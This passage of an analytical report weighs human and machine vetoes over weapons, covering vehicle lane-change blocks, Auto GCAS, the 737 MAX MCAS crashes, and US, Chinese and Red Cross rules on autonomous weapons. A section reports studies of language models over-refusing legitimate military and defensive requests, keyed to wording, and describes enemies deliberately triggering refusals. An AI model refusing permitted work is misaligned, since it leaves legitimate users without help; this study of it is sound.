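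Exercises could provide both rates, because the testers know which tracks are false. They would need to record each false track a crew stopped and each real one it stopped by mistake, in both quiet conditions and simulated raids. The Army already runs Patriot crews through tests in which some events depart from the script. Crews who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than crews ten hours into a quiet watch, so their results would be closer to the best a human veto can do than to its average.

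## Do machines block people in the right cases?

To judge a machine veto, like a human one, we need to know how often it stops mistaken orders and how often it stops sound ones. There is little evidence about weapons that block their operators, so most of what we know comes from cars, aircraft and language models.

### Three ways to stop a lane change

In case beta, Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer first has to work out what the driver intends, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror. It then checks whether the other lane is clear.

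If the lane isn't clear, the computer could simply warn the driver. It could also stiffen the steering wheel, which is a soft block because the driver can still change lanes by pushing harder. Or it could ignore the steering for a moment, which is a hard block. The probability of preventing an accident is:

- Hard block: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)
- Soft block: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft block)
- Warning: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning)

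A means that the driver is about to change lanes, U that the lane change is unsafe, and BO that the driver breaks it off. Quotation marks again show the computer's classification. A hard block doesn't depend on the driver breaking off the lane change, so it always prevents at least as many accidents as the other two.

When the lane is actually safe (S), the probability of a wrong intervention is P("A"|A) × P("U"|S) for all three. The next table uses an invented example in which the computer detects 95% of intended lane changes, recognises 90% of dangers and mistakes 5% of clear lanes for unsafe ones. Drivers in the example give way to 80% of soft blocks and 60% of warnings.

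| Method | Accidents prevented per 100 dangerous lane changes | Wrong interventions per 100 safe ones | Cost of a wrong intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | 86 | 5 | The driver can't change lanes |
| Soft block | 68 | 5 | The driver has to push harder |
| Warning | 51 | 5 | The driver is annoyed |

Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily reduce the number of wrong interventions. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk.

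A weapon's software has the advantage of receiving an order, so it doesn't have to infer what the operator intends. But it still has to determine whether the order is a mistake, which is usually much harder than checking for a car in the next lane.

People may also dislike being blocked. This would explain why drivers in a simulator accepted automatic braking more readily than a hard block on changing lanes, even though the computer never made a mistake and the block prevented accidents that warnings did not. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do something they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

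A soft block has been proposed as a compromise. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, adds that drivers sometimes prefer soft blocks to hard ones, although soft blocks may not stop every error.

### What a blocked shot costs

Suppose officers order 1,000 engagements, of which 20 are mistaken. A checker catches 90% of the mistaken orders and wrongly flags 3% of the other 980. If every flag automatically blocked the engagement, the checker would stop 18 mistaken engagements and about 29 correct ones.

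Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each loss is. Let B be the harm done by a bad shot and L the harm done by losing a good one. The hard block pays if:

18 × B > 29.4 × L, or B/L > 29.4 ÷ 18 ≈ 1.6

A bad shot therefore has to be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a lost good one. A bombing campaign should often pass this test, because planners can usually attack again. In missile defence, the answer depends on what the checker protects. Counting only deaths, the Vincennes's shot at an airliner (290 killed) was nearly eight times as bad as the Stark's failure to fire (37 killed). But a bad shot at a single-seat fighter kills at most one person, so a hard block that protected only fighters would fail the test if each lost shot cost as many lives as the Stark did. (Most lost shots would cost fewer, since another defence may stop the missile.)

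The result also depends on whether the checker catches mistakes that people miss. If it uses the same faulty data as the crew, it might catch only 20% of bad orders. It would then prevent four bad shots but also 29 good ones, so it would be worth using only if firing a bad shot were more than seven times as bad as losing a good one.

The Vincennes had correct data on the airliner, so a check for climbing aircraft with civilian codes could have blocked the shot. On the Gettysburg, a check that relied on the faulty IFF or Link 16 would probably have allowed both shots.

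A soft block changes the calculation because officers can override it and still take some of the good shots. Suppose they override 80% of the blocks on good shots and 30% of the blocks on bad ones. The table also shows what happens if half of those overrides come too late.

| Type of block | Bad shots stopped | Good shots lost | Worth having if a bad shot is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 18 | About 29 | more than 1.6 times as bad as a lost good one |
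| Soft, with time to override | About 13 | About 6 | more than 0.5 times as bad |
| Soft, with half the overrides too late | About 15 | About 18 | more than 1.2 times as bad |

With enough time, the soft block is better unless a bad shot is more than about 4.4 times as bad as losing a good one. The hard block stops five more bad shots than the soft block, but it also loses 24 more good ones.

The soft block does well here only because these officers can often tell when the machine is wrong. If they overrode half of all blocks regardless of whether the shot was good, the break-even would go back to 1.6.

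If the officer has already ordered the shot and doesn't respond, a warning lets the weapon fire, while a soft block stops it. A warning may therefore be safer for a ship under missile attack, even though it stops fewer mistakes.

### Pulling a pilot out of a dive

The best-documented success is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on F-16s since 2014. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a tight turn, become disoriented or focus too hard on a target. According to Air Force figures in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

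The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. In one case, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and woke up with the aircraft already recovering.

Auto GCAS resembles automatic braking when the pilot is unconscious, because it takes an action that the pilot has failed to take. If the pilot is disoriented and still steering towards the ground, it also blocks what the pilot is trying to do, as in case beta.

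The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm said on December 2, 2026, that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's web page gives the same numbers but is undated, so the true count may be higher by now. Israel is buying the system for its own F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers.

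Its designers put avoiding the ground last in their order of priorities. FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, lists the priorities that it shares with the F-16 system:

1. Do no harm. If the software can't verify its sensor readings, it switches itself off.
2. Do not interfere. It stays out of the way unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

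The software does nothing when it is unclear whether the aircraft needs to pull up, which is the reverse of the habit that Inagaki and Sheridan attribute to engineers. It works this way because pilots will turn the system off if it keeps pulling up when it doesn't need to. An unnecessary pull-up may also distract or disorient the pilot.

Pilots were wary of the system at first and insisted on having final authority, so an early test team let them override it at all times, according to NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre. Extensive testing and discussions with other test pilots "changed that attitude", though the system in service still has an override. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, says test flights that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure.

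The count of saves is strong evidence that the system works when a pilot needs it, but weaker evidence about how often the system intervenes wrongly, because it leaves out unnecessary pull-ups. However, the FAA VAIL project also reports that F-16s with the system had gone more than eight years without this type of crash, which suggests that pilots were leaving it switched on.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

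The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX also took control of an aircraft's pitch to prevent a crash. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down and prevent a stall. Unlike Auto GCAS, it could act on one sensor's reading without checking it against another's.

Fortune (2018) reported that on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the captain's sensor read more than 20 degrees higher than its counterpart. The software repeatedly lowered the nose after the pilots raised it, until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. In March 2019, another faulty sensor reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people.

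SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes the second flight. Shortly after take-off, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain used the electric trim switches to bring it partly back up, but five seconds after he stopped, MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots countered this and apparently cut the power to the trim system, so a third command did nothing. But without power, they could move the tail only with a hand wheel, which investigators thought would have taken too much force and time. The electric trim later worked again briefly, and a fourth command put the aircraft into its final dive.

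An override helps little if the person doesn't know what is blocking them or has to override it repeatedly. MCAS was nominally a soft block, because pilots could counter it with a switch or cut its power. But it could start again five seconds after they released the switch, and each new command made the aircraft harder to control. Boeing's training for the new model also hadn't covered MCAS.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. CBS News reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation, and found the result "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the crashes on faulty assumptions about pilots' responses, along with design flaws and poor oversight.

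Investigators disagree about how much the crews contributed to the crashes. The Ethiopian report names MCAS as the only probable cause. American and French investigators agree that MCAS malfunctioned but say the crew also made mistakes, and the Americans think following existing procedures would have saved the aircraft. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the crew's performance, and one investigator said all nine had to happen together for the crash to occur.

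Even if the American investigators are right, the design left very little room for error. Two crews in five months failed to overcome the same wrong intervention, which is a good reason to doubt that ordinary pilots could rely on the override.

Boeing's redesign makes MCAS more like Auto GCAS. In a statement published by Flightradar24, the company said that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column.

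### When language models refuse

Auto GCAS and MCAS each check a few physical measurements, but a language model has to interpret what someone has written before it can refuse an order. Recent tests have produced very different estimates of how often models refuse legitimate military requests.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Six models refused between 0.4% and 1.7% of the questions, and the rest refused none, which makes 33 refusals in almost 11,000 answers. Johns and colleagues had screened the questions to avoid violence. They also counted any answer other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some of the 33 may have been badly formatted answers.

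FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Soldiers might realistically ask these questions, but a model might consider them unsafe. DeepSeek R1 refused the fewest, at 25.8%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused the most, at 98.2%. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2%.

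The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures don't measure how often models refuse ordinary military requests. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose ones are unsuitable. The results still show that refusal rates vary widely between models, so an armed force can't assume that a new model will refuse the same requests as its old one.

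Whether a model refuses a request can depend more on the request's wording than on its purpose. *Defensive Refusal Bias* uses 2,390 examples from a US college competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as requests that meant the same thing in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack. Models were more likely to refuse when told that the user was authorized to do the task, perhaps because attackers say the same thing.

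A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, but the paper notes that an autonomous defensive agent can't. A missile crew could, but might not have time.

Johns and colleagues similarly suspect that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered some refusals. They found that refusals tended to involve high-consequence subjects, including when troops may open fire and how they should treat detainees. A low average refusal rate could therefore hide a much higher rate for the questions that matter most.

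*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested whether eight models would refuse requests that explicitly violated the laws of war. Most did, though not always clearly or consistently. But these violations are easier to recognize than an order to fire at a misidentified airliner, which sounds lawful.

None of these tests involved a model checking live orders to fire, so we can't use their refusal rates as estimates in the 1,000-shot example. They do suggest that a 3% rate of wrongly blocked good shots may be optimistic for a check that works by reading language. If the rate were 25%, the check would block 245 good shots to stop the same 18 bad ones. It would then be worthwhile only if a bad shot were almost 14 times as bad as a lost good one.

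The Pentagon has shown interest in models that refuse less, an issue related to its dispute with Anthropic. For *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), The Intercept obtained contract text that described models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected this wording in a draft, and the Pentagon said no active contract with the company contains it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final version, but later withdrew that confirmation.

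FitzGerald and colleagues recommend removing all refusals from closed military models. This would prevent wrong refusals, but also right ones, including any refusal to help with a massacre. Johns and colleagues instead recommend training models to distinguish lawful requests from prohibited ones, and adding a separate checker that refers doubtful cases to a person. This approach seems better for planning, when a person has time to review those cases.

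### How an enemy could use a refusal

Anyone who knows what makes a machine refuse can try to trigger a refusal. An enemy could fake a red cross or an airliner's transponder signal, or fill its messages with words that make a language model refuse to analyse them. Campbell's *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* describes safety mechanisms that deny help to legitimate defenders even when they work as designed. An enemy could try to cause the same failure deliberately.

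Deception could quickly change whether a block is worth having. Suppose that all 980 good shots in the example are at missiles, and that the enemy makes one missile in ten look like an airliner. If the checker blocks every shot at a disguised missile, it will block about 124 good shots in total instead of 29, and the break-even will rise from 1.6 to almost 7. The enemy would probably also disguise the missiles that mattered most.

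Several replies are possible, but none is complete. Galliott and Scholz would deal with fake red crosses through the law and investigation afterwards, which is too slow for a ship under attack.

Air defence would do better to require evidence that is hard to fake. Airliners don't cruise a few metres above the sea or at 900 metres a second, so the checker could ignore an airliner's code from anything flying that low or that fast. An enemy could still fly a slow drone along an air route at an airliner's height, but would then give up the speed and low approach that make a missile hard to stop.

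Commanders could also make the block soft, so that an officer who recognises the trick in time can override it, or turn it off during a raid. Turning it off works faster but leaves any real airliner nearby unprotected, and an enemy might stage a small raid to make the crew turn it off.

### Which blocks suit air defence

Auto GCAS has an unusually easy task. It protects against a single danger, the ground doesn't move, and the laws of motion determine whether the aircraft can still avoid it. Pilots also almost never intend to fly into the ground, so the system has few legitimate commands to block by mistake. The original MCAS had a narrow task too, but it relied on one sensor and kept acting on that sensor's false readings. Even a system with a narrow task therefore needs reliable measurements and few false alarms.

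Some possible blocks for a warship come closer to Auto GCAS than others:

| The machine refuses to | What it has to know | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire through the ship's own mast | Where the gun is pointing | Hardly at all |
| Fire at a high, steady track that follows an air route and sends an airliner's code | The track's path, height, speed and code | By flying a drone like an airliner |
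| Fire at anything it classes as friendly or civilian | What the object is | By imitating anything the software accepts as friendly or civilian |
| Carry out any unlawful order | The facts, the law and sometimes the commander's reasons | By faking protected symbols or misleading the software about the facts |

The first could reasonably be a hard block, because the crew almost never has a good reason to fire through the mast. The second might have saved Iran Air flight 655, if the airliner's path had met its conditions. Whether the second block should be hard or soft depends on how many real airliners are nearby and how easily the enemy can imitate them.

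To block a mistaken order to fire on a friendly aircraft, a machine must be able to tell friendly aircraft from threats, which is the problem that makes air defence dangerous in the first place. If Patriot's software had been able to tell a Tornado from a missile in 2003, it wouldn't have reported a missile, and there would have been no mistaken order to block. A second identity check helps only if it uses information that the first classification lacked, such as another sensor or an up-to-date list of returning aircraft.

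## What laws, military policy and treaty talks require

Governments have written many rules about whether a person must be able to stop a weapon, but very few about whether the weapon may prevent a person from acting. Several of these rules treat missile defence as a special case.

The laws of war already contain a general duty to stop an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the attack would do excessive harm to civilians. The duty doesn't depend on who or what notices the mistake, so either a stop button or a weapon that aborts when it recognises a red cross could help an armed force comply. But the duty begins only once the mistake is apparent, so an operator who has four seconds to act and never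 learns that the track is a civilian jet has not broken it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It is an internal order that the Pentagon can change without asking Congress. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate".

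The directive does not require a human veto over every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Pentagon may build autonomous weapons without such supervision, but three senior officials must approve each weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

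Every weapon under the directive needs clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. If it uses AI, the Pentagon must also be able to disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. This power is weaker than a veto, because a captain who switches off a gun after it has hit the wrong aircraft has deactivated a misbehaving system without preventing the shot.

If a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, it counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The operator may select a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole class, such as every aircraft of a certain model. A captain who sets a gun to fire at anything that approaches fast and low from the north is therefore using an autonomous weapon, even though the captain chose the settings.

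The directive also addresses the kind of confusion that contributed to the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, when a tactical director readied a launcher without realising that it would fire. It requires displays to show the system's status and to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. This requirement may protect more aircraft than the phrase about judgment does, because testers can check whether a crew knows which mode its weapon is in.

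### The exception for defences under attack

Supervised defences can skip the senior review if the military intends to use them against "materiel targets" (equipment) for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The exception covers the defence of staffed bases and crewed ships and vehicles, such as a warship protected by a Phalanx gun. A similar exception covers the defence of uncrewed craft.

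The directive's other requirements still apply, including realistic testing, legal review and trained operators. The exception covers a defence only if an operator supervises it. American policy therefore makes a human veto a condition of the exception in situations where people have the least time to use one.

How strict that condition is depends on what "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" means. On a strict reading, shooting down one airliner is unacceptable, so the operator must be able to stop the first burst. A gun whose veto window is shorter than human reaction time would then not count as operator-supervised and would need senior approval. On a looser reading, the operator only needs to be able to stop the gun before it moves on to more targets. The directive gives no figure in seconds that would settle which reading applies.

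Limiting targets to equipment has the same weakness as Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defences aimed at objects, because both depend on what the military intends to hit. The Patriot crew that fired at the British Tornado would probably have complied with this limit, since it was trying to hit a missile.

The directive acknowledges a trade-off between missed threats and wrongful shots. Its glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing. Accepting some risk is sensible for a ship's last line of defence. But the directive doesn't state how many wrongful shots would be acceptable for each missile stopped, so the people who design, test and approve each weapon have to decide.

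### The overdue rewrite

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also put the deadline in early September. No revised directive appears to have become public by December 8, which leaves the 2023 version as the latest published one. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, since the memorandum required it to issue an update but did not mention publication.

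The White House gave only general instructions. The new directive must respect the chain of command, fit the memorandum's AI policies, and undergo yearly review. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who stops a shot is taking corrective action, and so is an engineer who fixes the software a week after a bad shot. A revised directive could therefore satisfy the memorandum whether or not it requires a human veto.

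A week after Trump signed it, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops, allies and partners. Gallego asked how Hegseth would reduce the risk if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The concern for allies has a precedent, because Patriot killed three airmen in 2003, two of them British.

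In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the directive's definitions and complains that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. For air defence, "operator-supervised" would be a good definition to update first. A revision could require the Pentagon to measure each weapon's veto window and show that a trained crew can use it.

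### A House bill that exempts missile defence

In July, a bipartisan group of House members proposed putting some of these duties into law. H.R. 9729, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would apply to any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled system. The defense secretary would have to set up procedures to:

- identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force
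- require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever someone decides to use one of these systems to kill deliberately
- for the first five years, have a commander or operator verify each target with a second source that AI did not exclusively generate.

Because the second duty uses the word "or", oversight alone would satisfy it. Approval and a human in the loop both suggest that a person must say yes, but oversight could mean only that someone is watching and can say no, so the bill would allow a veto rule. The duty also applies to the decision to use the system, so a captain might meet it by deciding once to switch a weapon to automatic, without reviewing individual shots.

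*Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (Office of Congressman Tom Barrett, 2026) describes the goal as "meaningful human oversight", but the bill itself leaves out "meaningful". An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target, as one Israeli source described, might well meet the bill's oversight requirement even though such a short review is hardly meaningful.

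The third duty is also looser than a ban on relying on AI. A second source would qualify if AI had generated only part of it. Matching outputs from two systems that used the same outdated photograph could therefore satisfy the duty, as long as a person had contributed something to one of the files.

None of these duties would apply to "a United States missile defense system". A separate exemption covers other defences designed to engage missiles, munitions or other weapons used against the United States or its forces. The first exemption depends on the system, whatever its target, so Patriot would presumably remain exempt when it fired at an aircraft. The second doesn't mention attacks on allies, so the bill might cover an American anti-drone gun protecting an allied city, though it would exempt the same gun protecting American troops.

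Missile defences should be exempt from checking each target with a second source, because a crew with six seconds can't do it. Exempting them from the first duty is harder to justify. Before a ship sails, the Navy could write down who may switch its gun to automatic, who supervises it and who can stop it. This would take no time during a battle, and would make it harder for an inquiry to blame whoever happened to be at the console.

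Wesley and Poynton, commenting on the bill in Small Wars Journal (2026), want Congress to define responsibility across the whole chain of decisions and not reduce it to "who clicks last". The bill's first duty partly does this by separating authorising force from supervising and ending it, but it doesn't require commanders to set the confidence and abort thresholds that Wesley and Poynton want.

The secretary would also have to report within a year on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. The report would have to cover these drawbacks but not the procedures' benefits. If an officer's check stopped a strike on a school, the secretary would have to report it as force prevented, but would not have to say that the target was wrong.

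The bill's sponsors introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 16, and the House referred it to its Armed Services Committee. Unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or its terms become law through another bill, it will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Senator Kelly's provision

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would not prohibit autonomous weapons that intercept incoming threats "where human supervision remains part of the operational design". H.R. 9729 has no such condition and exempts missile defences whether or not anyone supervises them.

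Kelly defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander or operator's ability to understand the weapon's situation, "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. This definition combines a human veto with part of what supporters of meaningful human control want. The bill would also require regular tests of whether operators can identify targets and assess threats manually, and a way for them to report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

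The bill requires weapons to have a mechanism for stopping them only "when appropriate given system design", and its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer could argue that a stop control is inappropriate for a gun that fires faster than anyone can react. The wording allows weapons such as Trophy, but it would also let a designer remove the veto by building a faster weapon.

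A less noticed part of the bill would require the Pentagon to keep a central record of incidents, modelled on aviation reporting systems. This could help show whether people overrule machines in the right cases, because the record would include cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". It would therefore include crews that stopped a shot at a friendly jet, whereas today the public may hear only about crews that failed to stop one. The record would be less useful for counting mistaken vetoes, because stopping a shot at a real missile doesn't fit as clearly into any of the listed categories.

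Kelly introduced the bill on June 4. By mid-June he had added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Office of Senator Kelly (2026) said the amendment contains key provisions of the stand-alone bill and codifies Directive 3000.09. Codifying the directive would matter because of NSPM-11, since the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but not a statute.

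The House committee's version was less specific than the Senate panel's and deferred more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It required the Pentagon to update its policy while considering many of the same issues. The two versions would have had quite different effects, since an instruction to consider human responsibility leaves the Pentagon free to decide how much of it to require.

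On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own June version and the one the House passed on July 22. Kelly's announcement dates from the committee stage, so it doesn't show whether the provision survived the negotiations. The negotiated bill was not yet law on December 8, and Kelly's provision has no legal force until the bill is enacted.

The compromise includes sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on operational autonomy for uncrewed ships, according to the contents list of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Congress is therefore legislating for more autonomy in some weapons while arguing over its limits.

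### Nuclear weapons

The case for an approval rule is clearest for a nuclear launch, which should not happen unless someone approves it. American officials have usually meant such a rule when they talk about keeping a human "in the loop". In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In October 2024, guidance accompanying NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on AI, barred agencies from using AI to remove that person.

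NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although it ordered a classified annex that might. Rescinding the guidance removed one explicit, public ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mean that the United States now allows this.

The firmest remaining public commitment is probably in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. In it, Congress stated that American policy is that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" when carrying out a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. A president can't repeal this with a memorandum, but it only declares policy and covers less than the guidance did.

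The older wording applied to both informing and carrying out the president's decision. Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the false Soviet alarm in 1983, was responsible only for informing his leaders' decision. A government could require a human action for every launch and still replace officers like Petrov with software that passed each alarm straight to the president.

The Senate committee's June draft included a new restriction that would essentially ban using AI or autonomous technology to launch nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The restriction is firmer than a declaration of policy, but it faces the same uncertainty as Kelly's provision.

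China made a similar commitment in November 2024, when President Xi Jinping met Biden in Lima and both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and had no means of verification. It too covered only the decision to use the weapons, not the warnings that might prompt that decision. The agreement between rivals is still valuable because neither can easily defend an automatic launch system after publicly rejecting one.

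Nuclear weapons also provide an old example of a machine veto. Coded locks called permissive action links prevent crews from arming many American warheads without the right code, and crews can't override them. Armed forces accept this hard block because it enforces the chain of command. The locks check only the code, so they wouldn't block a president's mistaken order if it came with valid codes.

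### The Red Cross and China

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for human supervision, including "timely intervention and deactivation", and limits on what they may attack, where and for how long.

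A stop button meets the "timely" condition only if the operator can use it before the shot. Read strictly, this condition would rule out some automatic defences that navies have used for decades. The Red Cross's other limits leave the operator less to correct, but they don't remove the need for a veto because they work only if the gun can distinguish a missile from a jet.

China also treats the ability to stop a weapon as essential, but it proposes a much narrower ban. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The unacceptable kind has five characteristics:

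- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
- It can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, which is the natural reading, almost any manufacturer could escape the ban by adding an off switch, even if nobody would have enough time to recognise a mistake. A weapon that never changed its behaviour would also escape, even if nobody could stop it.

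The paper's description of acceptable weapons is more demanding. They may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A warship's gun would meet this last condition if "suspend" means switching off automatic mode, but not if it means stopping a shell already fired. A weapon could also fall into neither of China's two categories if it fails the conditions for acceptability but lacks some of the five unacceptable characteristics.

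### The Geneva talks

Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Decisions require consensus, so a few determined states can block a proposal. In 2019 the governments agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. One is that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to machines. Another is that people and machines may interact in various ways and at different stages of a weapon's life. A captain who approved a gun's limits the night before an attack could satisfy both principles without having a veto during it.

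The negotiating text goes further by calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the phrase is open to dispute. A state could argue that very little control is appropriate in a six-second engagement. A commander can also exercise "judgement" in advance, while "control" suggests a power that lasts until the weapon fires. This difference may help explain why American diplomats, whose own policy rests on judgment, refused the words "human control" in March.

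On November 21, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft them, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The decision therefore does not require anyone to fit a stop button, and a binding requirement may never follow.

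Wesley and Poynton argue that international limits will matter only if they come with verification, deterrence and consequences for cheating. Rules about vetoes are especially hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking whether a gun is in automatic mode or needs approval to fire, and a crew can change the setting in a moment. Logs of each engagement would be better evidence, but few navies would show them to a rival.

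### What the texts allow a machine to refuse

People worried about weapons that fire too readily wrote these texts, so they are mostly about stopping a machine from firing. The next table compares how the main texts apply to a missile defence.

| Text | Must a person be able to stop it? | May it refuse a person's order? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, unless senior officials approve an unsupervised weapon | It must stop or consult the operator if it can't stay within set limits |
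| NSPM-11 | It must be controllable, which may not mean a veto | No direct rule, but vendors may not hold the power to prevent its use |
| H.R. 9729 | No, because missile defences are exempt | No rule |
| Kelly's stand-alone bill | Yes, where appropriate to the design | No direct rule, but crews should have manual control if an enemy deceives the system |
| Red Cross position | Yes, and in time | No rule |
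| China's 2022 paper | Yes, for a weapon to be acceptable | No rule |

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring a machine veto. It says a weapon must complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a particular truck within a marked area, and the truck drives out of it. The drone must then break off or request input from the operator. The limit is a soft block if the drone requests input, because the operator can tell it to continue, and closer to a hard block if the drone breaks off, at least for that attack.

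In either case, the drone is enforcing the commander's own instructions. The directive has no rule for when a machine's data suggest that an order within those limits is mistaken, as when a captain orders a shot at an airliner that the crew has misidentified. It requires senior reviewers to check that a weapon's way of selecting and engaging targets accounts for risks to "non-targets". A check for airliner transponders would be one way to satisfy them. But that check must also be consistent with what the commander and operator intend, which fits a soft block better than a hard one.

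A critic could argue that a hard block breaks the directive's central rule, because the officer on watch can no longer exercise judgment over that shot. The Navy could answer that the admiral exercised that judgment by approving the block. The rule refers to both commanders and operators, and to "appropriate levels", so its wording gives each side some support.

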